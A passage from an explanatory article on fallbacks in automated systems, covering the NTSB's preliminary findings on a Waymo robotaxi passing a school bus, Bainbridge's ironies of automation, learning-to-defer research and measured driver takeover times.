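# Handing control to a weaker fallback in the hardest situations

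## What a fallback is and why it is called at the worst moment

Most automated systems have limits, and their designers usually arrange for a fallback to take over when a system reaches them. The fallback may be a person, such as the driver of a partly automated car or an operator in a power station's control room, or it may be a second machine or simply a stop. The idea is old and mostly sensible, but the situations that reach the fallback are often the hardest ones, and it may handle them worse than the system it replaces. Psychologists who studied industrial automation described this problem in the early 1980s, and it now occurs in robotaxis, hospitals and the supervision of AI systems.

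An incident in Austin, Texas, shows such an arrangement at work. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing those signals and to stay stopped. An empty driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

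There was no crash. Four other cars had already passed the bus by the time the agent replied, and another followed the Waymo past it.

The findings NTSB released on 3 March 2026 are preliminary and subject to change. NTSB has not determined a probable cause and gives no reason for the agent's answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

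Waymo's filing in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes a software fault the company had already found. It could make a car stop for a school bus and then move off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its arm. Waymo said that it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025, two months before the Austin incident. But most of the reported violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out why. The car in the 12 January incident had stopped correctly before it requested help, but it is not yet known how many of the later violations began with a wrong answer from a person and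 how many with the software alone.

### The parts of a handover

The *primary controller* is the person or machine that normally does the task, here the car's driving software. The *trigger* is the rule or signal that decides when control passes to something else. In Austin, it was whatever made the software send a query instead of waiting. The *handover* is the transfer of full control or of a single decision. The *fallback* is whatever takes over when the primary controller stops or something stops it, here the agent in Michigan.

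The car in Michigan put one question to a person, got the wrong answer and drove on, so for that decision the person was the fallback. Vehicle engineers would object to that label. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, treats remote assistance as information or advice and reserves "fallback" for whoever drives the car on or brings it to a halt. Waymo makes the same distinction, saying in a statement quoted by Futurism that its agents give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". This is right about steering and braking, since the agent in Michigan did neither. But how freely the software rejects bad advice is in some doubt. Senator Markey's office investigated seven operators of automated vehicles in 2026 and reported that every one of them claimed its system would ignore dangerous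 advice. The office pointed to the NTSB's findings on Waymo as a reason to question the claim.

Fallbacks come in three kinds. The most familiar is a person. The second is a simpler machine, such as a backup computer that can steer a car to the roadside at low speed and do little else. The third is a safe stop, a stable state that keeps risk low, such as a halted car or a plant that has shut itself down. Designers often use them in sequence, so that the car stops by itself if the person does not respond.

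The levels of driving automation largely specify which kind of fallback applies. The three that matter here differ in who must act when the system reaches its limit.

- At Level 2 the driver must act, at once and perhaps without any warning. There are events that the system cannot recognise, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time.
- At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car sends a takeover request. The car goes on driving for at least several seconds after the request.
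- At Level 4 no person has to respond. The system itself must be able to reach a safe stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition.

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart for the public, describes the last step more bluntly as "system drives, you ride". The Waymo car in Austin was a Level 4 vehicle.

These levels describe the role that a designer expects each party to play, and SAE International states that they do not depend on actual performance. A driver who ignores the road while the cruise control runs still counts as the driver. A Level 3 label therefore identifies a person as the fallback but gives no evidence that the person is a good one. The standard also treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and notes that being able to do one does not mean being able to do the other. It even allows the makers of Level 4 cars to bar people from taking over at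 all, to reduce the risk of a crash.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of why the human might be the worse choice is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic equipment kept the process steady and human operators stood by in case something went wrong, but she also used some examples from the flight deck.

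Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable, and so automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever proved too difficult to automate. The designer does not choose these leftover tasks for how well people do them, and one of them is taking over when the automation fails.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills like this fade without use, especially the sense of when to make a correction and how large it should be. An expert who has been watching a computer do the work may therefore control the process like a beginner when taking over. If the output starts to swing, the operator then has trouble telling whether the original fault or the attempt to correct it is the cause, and has the extra work of compensating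 for the clumsy corrections.

If someone has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and fixing it calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment. Automation tends to make the operator less skilled and busier.

Operators who rarely run a plant by hand lose knowledge as well as dexterity. People learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing what their actions do, and the less they use that knowledge, the harder it is to recall. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

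An operator in manual control also keeps a mental picture of what the plant is doing, made up more of predictions and earlier decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to form, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't get that time and, if the situation demands quick action, has to act on very little information.

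Telling the operator to watch more carefully does not help much. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than the person can.

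Despite these problems, Bainbridge still accepts people as fallbacks in some cases, depending on how much time there is and the consequences of stopping. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so something must stabilise it. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person may be an adequate fallback. If a failure runs its course in seconds, the fallback must be a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks the plant should not be built.

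The paper is an argument, with a modest number of studies behind it, and it contains no measurement of how much worse a takeover goes than ordinary operation. Its lasting value is that it can be taken apart and tested. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Control passes to the fallback when the primary controller is at its limit.
2. The situations found at that limit are hard for the fallback too.
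3. The fallback arrives with less practice, less information and less time than a controller that has been doing the task all along.
4. So the fallback performs worst when the system needs it most.

"Worst" in the conclusion compares the fallback with its own performance on an ordinary day. This doesn't mean the primary controller would have done better, because it was in difficulty too. Whether a handover was a mistake depends on which of the two would have done better in the same situation.

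### Where the argument can fail

Control passes at the system's limit almost by design, since a car that can handle a situation doesn't need help. Senator Markey's office describes remote agents as helping cars through "a difficult or confusing driving situation or road condition". The trigger determines how deep into trouble the system is when it hands over control, and a late trigger can be dangerous. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine, which should have made the aircraft turn to the right. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet in a vertical dive before they recovered it, severely damaged.

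The case comes from Donald Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), partly a reply to the line of thought that Bainbridge began. Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that automation helps least when the workload is highest, and that manual skills may decay. But he mainly blamed poor feedback. If the captain of the 747 had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot, the first officer would probably have remarked, well before the limit, on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason. Norman also described a case without automation. After a 1979 crash in which a captain had probably become incapacitated during the landing, investigators looked at an earlier United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated on the approach. A quarter of the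 simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice and put things right.

If Norman is correct, the third premise is true partly because of how the primary controller is designed. A controller that reports its growing difficulty gives the fallback time and information it would otherwise lack. But this reply is weaker than it looks, because it rests on a few accidents and two thought experiments, Norman concedes that nobody yet knew how to present such feedback well, and better feedback doesn't restore the skills of a pilot who is out of practice. Researchers have since measured how much a sudden takeover worsens performance, mostly with drivers in simulators, and how much skill people lose without practice.

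The second premise looks least secure, because a situation that is hard for a machine need not be hard for a person. SAE International's standard gives the example of a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. The standard also describes a Level 3 system that drives only in motorway traffic jams and hands back control when the traffic clears. The system has reached its limit, but the driver takes over on an open road. Bainbridge grants at the end of her paper that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers", which suggests that the premise holds best for emergencies and may not hold at all when a car has stopped and is waiting for help.

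By that reasoning, the Austin case should have gone well. Waymo requires its remote agents to hold driving licences, and most licensed drivers can tell whether a school bus has its lights on. The car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was, so there was no emergency. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the cause, since Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. Perhaps the agent had a poor view of the bus, misread the question, or was not paying attention. A poor view would support the third premise, that a fallback takes over without enough information, but would have no bearing on the second. We can't tell which explanation is right until the NTSB finishes its work.

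The four-step argument leaves out another reason to hand over control. Designers sometimes choose a fallback they know is less capable because they trust it more. A halted car is useless as transport, but its behavior is predictable. Bainbridge made a related point in 1983, writing that people would stay involved in automated plants partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human in them. Under some proposals for supervising AI, a powerful model's doubtful actions go to a weaker model or a person whose aims the developers trust more. Designers who make this choice accept a drop in competence in advance, but they still need to know how large it is.

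## How the competence gap is defined and when handing over helps

The size of that drop depends on which cases one counts. A fallback's overall record mostly reflects ordinary cases, but in service it gets only the *deferred cases*, the ones that the trigger sends to it. The *competence gap* compares the two parties on those cases alone:

> competence gap = the primary controller's expected performance on the deferred cases, minus the fallback's expected performance on the same cases, as it is when called

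Handing over makes things worse on average if the gap is positive and helps if it is negative. When the gap is negative, the fallback is *complementary*, meaning that it does better than the primary controller on the deferred cases, regardless of its average performance across all cases.

The primary controller's half of this comparison is hard to observe because it never finishes a case the fallback has taken. Ordinary records therefore don't show how it would have done, or how large the gap is. The fallback's performance also depends on its state at the handover. Testing a driver who is alert, with both hands on the wheel, doesn't measure how well the same driver would take over after twenty minutes of reading.

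Performance usually means the share of cases decided correctly, but the definition works with any score. If some mistakes do far more harm than others, the score should reflect that. Suppose a driverless car has stopped near a school bus and is 95% sure that it may go, and that passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason. Driving on has an expected loss of 5 (a 5% chance of losing 100), while staying put has an expected loss of 0.95 (a 95% chance of losing 1). Staying put is therefore the better choice, even though it is unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

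### Why a fallback falls short of its own average

A fallback often does worse on the deferred cases than its average suggests. This shortfall has four possible parts.

- *Case difficulty* is the loss that comes from the cases themselves. Even a well-practised, fully informed and unhurried fallback would suffer it.
- *Handover cost* is the loss from starting cold, with little time or knowledge of the situation.
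- *Disuse* is the loss from lack of practice, because the primary controller normally does the work.
- *Overload* is the loss from having too much to do at the moment of the call, for instance several calls at once.

An evaluator can measure each part of the shortfall by changing one condition at a time. The first test uses the fallback at its best on an ordinary mix of cases. The second switches to the deferred cases, and later tests add a cold start, then people who are out of practice, and finally several cases at once. Each drop in performance is the size of one part, and the drops add up to the whole shortfall. The sizes depend somewhat on the order of the changes, since someone out of practice probably loses more from a cold start than someone who did the job yesterday.

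The split is still useful because each part has a different remedy. Earlier warnings reduce the performance lost during handover, drills reduce disuse, and more staff reduce overload. None of these makes the cases easier, so if difficulty accounts for most of the shortfall, the designer needs a different fallback or a different trigger.

Bainbridge's argument is about this shortfall, but the decision to hand over also depends on how far the primary controller falls below its average on the same cases:

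> competence gap = gap in average performance + fallback's shortfall − primary controller's shortfall

A fallback can do much worse than usual and still be the right choice, provided that the primary controller's own shortfall is large enough.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases, 900 easy and 100 hard, and the trigger correctly distinguishes them. The designer can choose between two fallbacks, X and Y. The last column gives the accuracy of the whole system when the primary controller handles the easy cases and the fallback handles the hard ones.

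| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases | System after handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary controller alone | 98% | 68% | 95.0% | no handover |
| Fallback X | 94% | 60% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Fallback Y | 88% | 80% | 87.2% | 96.2% |

Fallback X has a better average than Y by 3.4 points, but the system gets 942 cases right with X and 962 with Y. The primary controller gets 950 right on its own, so choosing the fallback with the better average makes the system worse than having no handover.

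The competence gap is 8 points for X (68 − 60) and −12 points for Y (68 − 80). The effect on the system follows directly, because the gap applies only to the share of cases that change hands:

> system accuracy = primary controller's accuracy − share of cases deferred × competence gap

For X this gives 95.0 − 0.1 × 8 = 94.2, and for Y it gives 95.0 + 0.1 × 12 = 96.2. The difference comes from their shortfalls on the hard cases, where X drops 30.6 points below its average and Y drops only 7.2. The primary controller drops 27 points, so X has both a lower average and a larger shortfall than the primary controller.

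So far, the fallbacks' whole shortfall comes from case difficulty. Suppose a cold start, lack of practice and overload together take another 12 points off either fallback's score on the hard cases. X falls to 48%, and the system to 93.0%. Y falls to 68%, level with the primary controller, and the system returns to 95.0%. Y has lost its advantage, although the cases are the same and it would still score 80% on them without those three handicaps.

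Whether handing over helps depends as much on the trigger as on the fallback. Y gains 12 points on each hard case but loses 10 on each easy one (98 − 88), so handing over to Y helps only if more than about 45% of the deferred cases are hard. If the trigger defers so many easy cases that the share of hard ones falls below that, the same two parties have a positive gap.

### The rule for a single case

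Group averages are enough to choose between X and Y, but a trigger has to work on one case at a time. Let *p* be the primary controller's chance of being right on that case and *f* the fallback's chance when called. Calling the fallback may also carry a penalty *c*, such as an expert's fee, a delay or extra computing time. The designer has to express this penalty in the same unit as accuracy, so a penalty of 0.05 means that 20 calls are as bad as one wrong answer. Performance lost through a cold start is not part of *c*, because *f* already includes it.

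Each case adds *p* to the expected score if the primary controller keeps it, and *f* − *c* if the fallback takes it. The total is the sum over all cases, so the designer gets the highest total by choosing the larger amount in each case, which means handing over only if *f* − *c* > *p*.

In the example, Y is worth calling on a hard case as long as the penalty for calling it is below 0.12. X is not worth calling even with no penalty, because the primary controller does better than X on both kinds of case. The derivation assumes that one call does not affect how well the fallback performs on the next, which is false when the fallback gets more calls than it can handle.

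*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves the version without a penalty. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) gives the version with a fixed penalty for each call.

An older rule does not take the fallback into account. In 1970 C. K. Chow studied classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of several categories, and the trade-off between their accuracy and how often they decline to answer. Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining, and the classifier declines whenever its chance of error is higher than that penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

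This is the best possible rule when every rejected case carries the same penalty, whatever happens to it next. It is also the best when the fallback is equally good at everything, because *f* is then constant and the designer only has to compare *p* with a fixed threshold. Under Bainbridge's second premise, however, *f* is not constant, because the situations at the primary controller's limit are hard for the fallback too. A designer who assumed that X's average of 90.6% applied to every case would expect to gain 22.6 points on each hard case by handing over, but would actually lose 8.

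The technical literature uses the name "Chow's rule" for two different rules. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the full comparison between the two parties, while Narasimhan and colleagues use it only for the version with a constant cost. The narrower use is the helpful one here because the two rules can lead to opposite decisions.

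### Learning to defer

Designers don't know *p* and *f* for each case, so a program has to learn from past data when to hand over. A branch of machine learning called *learning to defer* studies this problem. The primary controller is a classifier, and the fallback, called the expert, is a person or another model. The program learns from examples labeled with both the right answer and the expert's answer.

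David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the framework in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), extending earlier work on rejection by taking the human's decisions into account during training. But Mozannar and Sontag found that the loss function, which training tries to minimize, is not *consistent*. This means that minimizing the loss may not produce the best trigger, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. When they ran their own implementation of the method on a set of small photographs, it learned never to defer. As training went on, the classifier's loss shrank towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

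In their own method, Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, "defer", besides the ordinary categories. The loss always rewards the right category, and it also rewards deferring if the expert got that training example right. They prove that when this loss is minimized, each category's score is proportional to the probability that the category is correct, and the score for "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the expert is correct. Choosing the highest score then amounts to comparing *f* with *p*.

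The method also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with a majority group that the expert handles perfectly and a minority group that it doesn't. If a simple classifier that can only separate the data with a straight line is trained without accounting for the expert, it fits neither group well. It would be more useful if it fitted only the minority, since the expert can handle the majority. In 200 simulated trials, training the classifier to complement the expert beat training it separately by 6.4 percentage points on average.

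The advantage was smaller on photographs. The researchers simulated experts who knew some of ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest, and joint training scored about 1 point higher on average. The gap was larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five categories, the jointly trained system got 70.1% right, against 62.3% for the separate approach.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much a designer can lose by training the primary controller alone and adding the trigger afterwards. It measures each model's capacity by its VC dimension, roughly the number of examples the model can fit whatever their labels. In the worst case, the loss is between 1/(*d* + 1) and the trigger's capacity divided by *d*, where *d* is the primary controller's capacity. So the more flexible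 the primary controller, the less it gains from specialising around the fallback's weaknesses. It may still need the fallback, which can have information that training can't supply. For instance, a radiologist may have the patient's medical records when the software has only the X-ray.

Narasimhan and colleagues showed that when the price of a call, *c*, is above zero, Mozannar and Sontag's loss unexpectedly also gives some credit to every wrong category. With many categories, the difference between the right one and the others becomes very small, so a model with limited data easily confuses them. On a task with 100 categories, the classifier fitted even its training data worse as the price rose.

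They offer two repairs. A designer can train everything with the penalty for handing over set to zero, extract estimates of *p* and *f*, and restore the real penalty when the system makes decisions. Or the designer can freeze the classifier and train only the trigger with the real penalty. Both let a designer add a trigger to an existing system, which matters when the primary controller is impractical to retrain.

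Deferring can improve overall accuracy while widening the difference in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag also tested a classifier for offensive tweets, and measured the difference between how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system deferred by comparing confidence scores, it rose to 0.45. A designer who cares about such errors has to include them in the score, or the competence gap will not reflect them.

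### What happens with a weak expert

Most experiments in this field use an expert that is better than the classifier, at least on some large group of cases. Soen and colleagues also tested experts that were much worse overall. Their method adds a trigger to a trained classifier. It creates one version of the data that gives more weight to the cases the classifier handles well, and another that does the same for the expert. It then defers a case to the expert if the case fits the expert's version much better than the classifier's. They prove that an idealised form of this method gives the same trigger as comparing *f* − *c* with *p*.

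The method was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The primary controller was a small network that classified 67.57% of the pictures correctly. The expert was another network, trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. Its accuracy was 70.79% when trained on all the other pictures, 43.07% when trained on 4% of them, and 34.10% when trained on 2%. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system when a quarter of the cases went to the expert. The figures in brackets are competence gaps in percentage points, calculated by dividing the change in accuracy by the share of cases deferred.

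| How the trigger chose | Expert at 70.79% | Expert at 43.07% | Expert at 34.10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.38% (−3.2) | 61.45% (24.5) | 59.20% (33.5) |
| By the primary controller's confidence | 70.01% (−9.8) | 63.69% (15.5) | 62.94% (18.5) |
| By the best method tested | 70.36% (−11.2) | 66.51% (4.2) | 65.93% (6.6) |

Every trigger in the table improves on the primary controller when the expert is the strongest one, but does worse than it when the expert is weak. Chow's rule, which defers the cases on which the primary controller is least confident, loses almost 4 points with the 43% expert. The best method in both weak-expert columns is a version of Soen and colleagues' own, which removes most but not all of the loss.

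A random trigger hands over a fair sample of cases, so its gap equals the gap in average performance. With the 43% expert, triggering on low confidence gives a smaller gap, which means that the primary controller's lead is smaller on pictures where its confidence is low. It still leads by 15.5 points in the least confident quarter of the pictures. Results at other deferral rates show that the lead is about 27 points in the next quarter, 34 in the third, and 21 in the most confident. A likely explanation is that both networks struggle with the hardest pictures and both recognise many of the easiest ones, so the primary controller is furthest ahead in between. Low confidence does identify the cases where a handover does the least damage, but with this expert a handover is not worthwhile even there.

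These losses come partly from a quota. The weak-expert results start at a deferral rate of 25%, and there may not be enough dog pictures to fill it. A trigger allowed to defer less could avoid deferring any picture on which the expert is worse than the model. But designers do set quotas in practice, and a quota that suits a strong expert can do damage when a weaker expert replaces the strong one.

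A fallback with a lower average sometimes improved the system. On images of colon tissue in nine classes, Soen and colleagues used an expert trained on all the examples of three tumour-related classes and 20% of the examples of the others. The expert averaged about 83% and the primary controller about 85%, but sending the expert a quarter of the cases raised the system to about 87%, which corresponds to a competence gap of roughly −8 points. This expert is a real counterpart of fallback Y. The gain depended on a suitable trigger. One rival method, which tried to predict directly which network would be right, produced no gain with the same two networks.

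### When a model misapplies the rule

Even with perfect estimates of *p* and *f*, something has to apply the rule, and developers increasingly use small language models for this. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) tested four *typed decision models*, which choose one option from a fixed list instead of writing free text. Developers use such models to route requests, for example between a fast model and a slower, more capable one.

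The researchers gave each model a question with made-up estimates of how well the fast and slow models would answer it, the slow model's extra cost, and a weight for that cost. They instructed it to follow the rule derived earlier and defer only if the slow model's quality, minus the weighted cost, was higher than the fast model's quality. For each of 128 questions, they used one weight that made deferring correct and one that made it wrong. They also worded the rule in two logically equivalent ways: defer if the gain exceeds the weighted cost, and defer unless the fast option is at least as good after costs.

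None of the four models got both decisions right on any of the 128 questions, under either wording. Two of them, SemIf and JevK5, never deferred under either wording, so they could not serve as triggers. The errors of a third, Intern-Decision, depended on the wording. When the fast model was the right choice, Intern-Decision chose it on 125 questions under the first wording and on 68 under the second.

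One question was how many James Bond novels there are. The fast model's quality was 0.80. The slow model's was 0.95, or 0.85 after subtracting the weighted cost of 0.10, so deferring was correct. The fourth model, Kev, chose the fast option, but it deferred when the researchers supplied the two final values, 0.80 and 0.85. With the final values supplied, Kev and JevK5 got every pair of decisions right, while SemIf still got fewer than half right.

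Besides its problems with arithmetic, Intern-Decision often fails to choose a fallback option even when it has categorised the question correctly. In another test, Xie and colleagues used 329 questions that the model had already sorted into the right category. When that category had its own option on the list, the model chose it 97.9% of the time. When the category belonged under a catch-all fallback, defined as everything the other options did not cover, the model chose the fallback only 23.1% of the time.

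These models were small, with about 4 billion parameters each, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. One remedy is to leave as little of the rule as possible to the model. In a test on the full set of 500 questions, Intern-Decision only named the category, and ordinary code looked up where it belonged. This raised the share of questions on which it handled both arrangements correctly from 21.0% to 65.8%.

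### What if nobody knows the fallback's accuracy?

The most serious objection to the rule is that designers rarely know *f*. A person usually decides each case once, and a single right or wrong answer is little evidence of their chance of being right. Staff also change, and a new radiologist has different strengths and weaknesses. Without *f*, the designer has to use either the average, which leads to the wrong fallback in the 1,000-case example, or the primary controller's confidence, which fails when the expert is weak.

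Theory offers only limited support for relying on rough estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that errors in estimating the expert's error rate lower the system's performance by at most twice their average size, in addition to any loss from the classifier's own estimation errors. If the estimates of the expert's error rate are off by 5 points on average, these errors lower performance by at most 10 points compared with the best possible trigger. This is a worst case, since a bad estimate does harm only when it changes the decision. But 10 points is far more than the 1.2 points gained in total by handing over to Y.

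A designer may also be able to avoid estimating *f* directly. The rule requires only knowing which side is better, and Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that this is easier to learn than the expert's exact error rate. Mozannar and Sontag's loss depends on whether the expert is right, not on which wrong answer the expert gives, so they trained a model to predict the expert's mistakes from 5,000 labelled images and used its predictions to fill in the other 50,000. The system reached 96.3%, compared with 95.2% for the simulated human annotator alone. Charusaie and colleagues have the program choose which cases to show the expert, so that it finds the boundary of the expert's competence with as few labels as possible.

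The method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) needs even fewer labels. It first uses conformal prediction to turn the classifier's output into a short list of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has one answer, the system accepts it. If it has several, the system sends the case to the available expert with the best record of distinguishing between those particular answers.

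On a set of skin lesion images, this took 840 labelled images per expert, whereas the usual methods used 8,000. The classifiers alone were right on 81% to 84% of the cases, and the best expert on 80.6%. Together they reached about 90%, with the experts taking 32% to 39% of the cases. This is another example of complementary fallbacks, but the experts were simulated, and the researchers had built in their strengths and weaknesses.

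Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an expert is equally good at all cases of the same class. This is the assumption behind Chow's rule, applied within each class. If a classifier defers a melanoma because it looks unusual, the expert's record on typical melanomas may overstate how well the expert will do on this one. Methods that learn from individual cases can detect these differences, but only with much more data. On a set of everyday photographs, the strongest rival method needed at least 11,400 labels per expert to reliably beat Bary and colleagues' method, which used 1,500.

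Another problem, which more labels would not solve, is that none of the experts in these experiments had just taken over from a machine, after weeks without practice or in the middle of another call. They were simulations, other networks, or people labelling images at their own desks. Their records measure case difficulty but not the other three parts of the shortfall, so a trigger that relies on them will overestimate *f*. In the 1,000-case example, an overestimate of 12 points was enough to hide the loss of Y's whole advantage.

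## The cost of taking over: drivers who must resume control

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of handing over control most thoroughly in driving. In the usual experiment, a volunteer reads or plays a game in a simulator while the car drives itself, and then has to take over. Most of this work concerns Level 3 systems, whose drivers need not watch the road. The experiments measure how quickly drivers respond and how well they drive afterwards, and a good result on one measure can accompany a bad result on the other.

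### What happens during a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway while its driver watches a video. A takeover then goes roughly as follows.

1. The system detects a limit ahead, such as a blocked lane, missing lane markings or the end of the stretch of road where it can operate.
2. It sends a takeover request, usually a sound together with an icon, and goes on driving, perhaps while slowing down.
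3. The driver looks up at the road and brings hands and feet back to the controls.
4. The driver works out what is happening and what to do about it, which may include checking the mirrors.
5. The driver makes a first deliberate input with the steering wheel or the brake.
6. The driver completes the manoeuvre and gets the car under stable control.

*Takeover time* runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. The *time budget* runs from the same request to the moment the automation stops or the car reaches the hazard. The driver has only the time left in the budget after that first input to complete the manoeuvre.

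*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that an input generally counts as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. Other researchers stop timing the takeover when the driver's hands touch the wheel or press a button, so results from different experiments are not always comparable.

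The steps overlap, and a driver can be holding the wheel before knowing what is on the road, much like Bainbridge's operator who has reached the control panel but does not yet understand the state of the plant. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready across scenarios, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex.

### How long drivers take

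The largest set of takeover times comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more, since each figure is an average over a group.

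In the experiment with the longest time, drivers took nearly 20 seconds because a 60-second countdown gave them no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues explain such results with a distinction from earlier research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare adjust their seats and check their mirrors before taking over. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what they had been doing.

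Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the influences on takeover time. Their baseline is a Level 3 driver who is looking at a fixed screen, hears an audible request and faces an urgent hazard with no other traffic to consider. Each other row in the table changes one condition.

| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
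| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Other road users affect the choice of action | 2.58 s |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The request adds vibration | 1.80 s |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |
| The system is Level 2, so the driver should be watching | 1.62 s |

Practice makes a large difference too. In experiments that compared first and second takeovers, drivers were about one second faster on the second. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, many of the averages probably include practised responses. An owner whose car has run without trouble for months may be slower than those averages.

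Drivers also take over more slowly in traffic. Körber and colleagues (2016) tested younger and older drivers, some of whom were having a simulated phone conversation. Averaged over the four groups in Liang and colleagues' table, takeover time was 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.4 in moderate traffic, but only 3.5 in dense traffic. *Taking over control from highly automated vehicles* (2016), which appears to describe the same 72 drivers, reports that traffic also led to more collisions. The conversation made no difference to takeover time.

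But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times. This may be because the studies with heavier traffic also used more urgent hazards. Zhang and colleagues suspected the same problem when they found, surprisingly, that takeover times were shorter in studies that required more complicated responses. An experiment that changes only the traffic avoids this problem, so Körber and colleagues' result is better evidence of traffic's effect.

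### Why the average misleads

The average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, well within the 7-second time budget that researchers often give distracted drivers. But takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, while a few take much longer and pull the average up. In the 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher.

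In an experiment described by Liang and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2021) found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard to keep collisions down to a chosen rate. With a 7-second budget, a driver must therefore respond within 3 seconds. If individual takeover times follow a right-skewed (log-normal) distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds, 12% above the median, then by a rough calculation about a third of drivers would miss that deadline, even though the average time meets it. Extending the budget to 10 seconds would cut that share to about 3%.

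These shares are only illustrative, because real drivers would hurry more as the hazard got closer. But a time budget that is long enough for the average driver can still be too short for a large minority. Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the correlation between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation was 0.82. A driver holding a phone is therefore likely to be slower on average and harder to predict.

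The published averages also omit the worst outcome, which is a driver who never responds. Such drivers have no takeover time, so some experiments excluded them from the mean. Zhang and colleagues warn that real accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that manufacturers cannot use their results to determine a safe time budget.

### Fast responses are not always good ones

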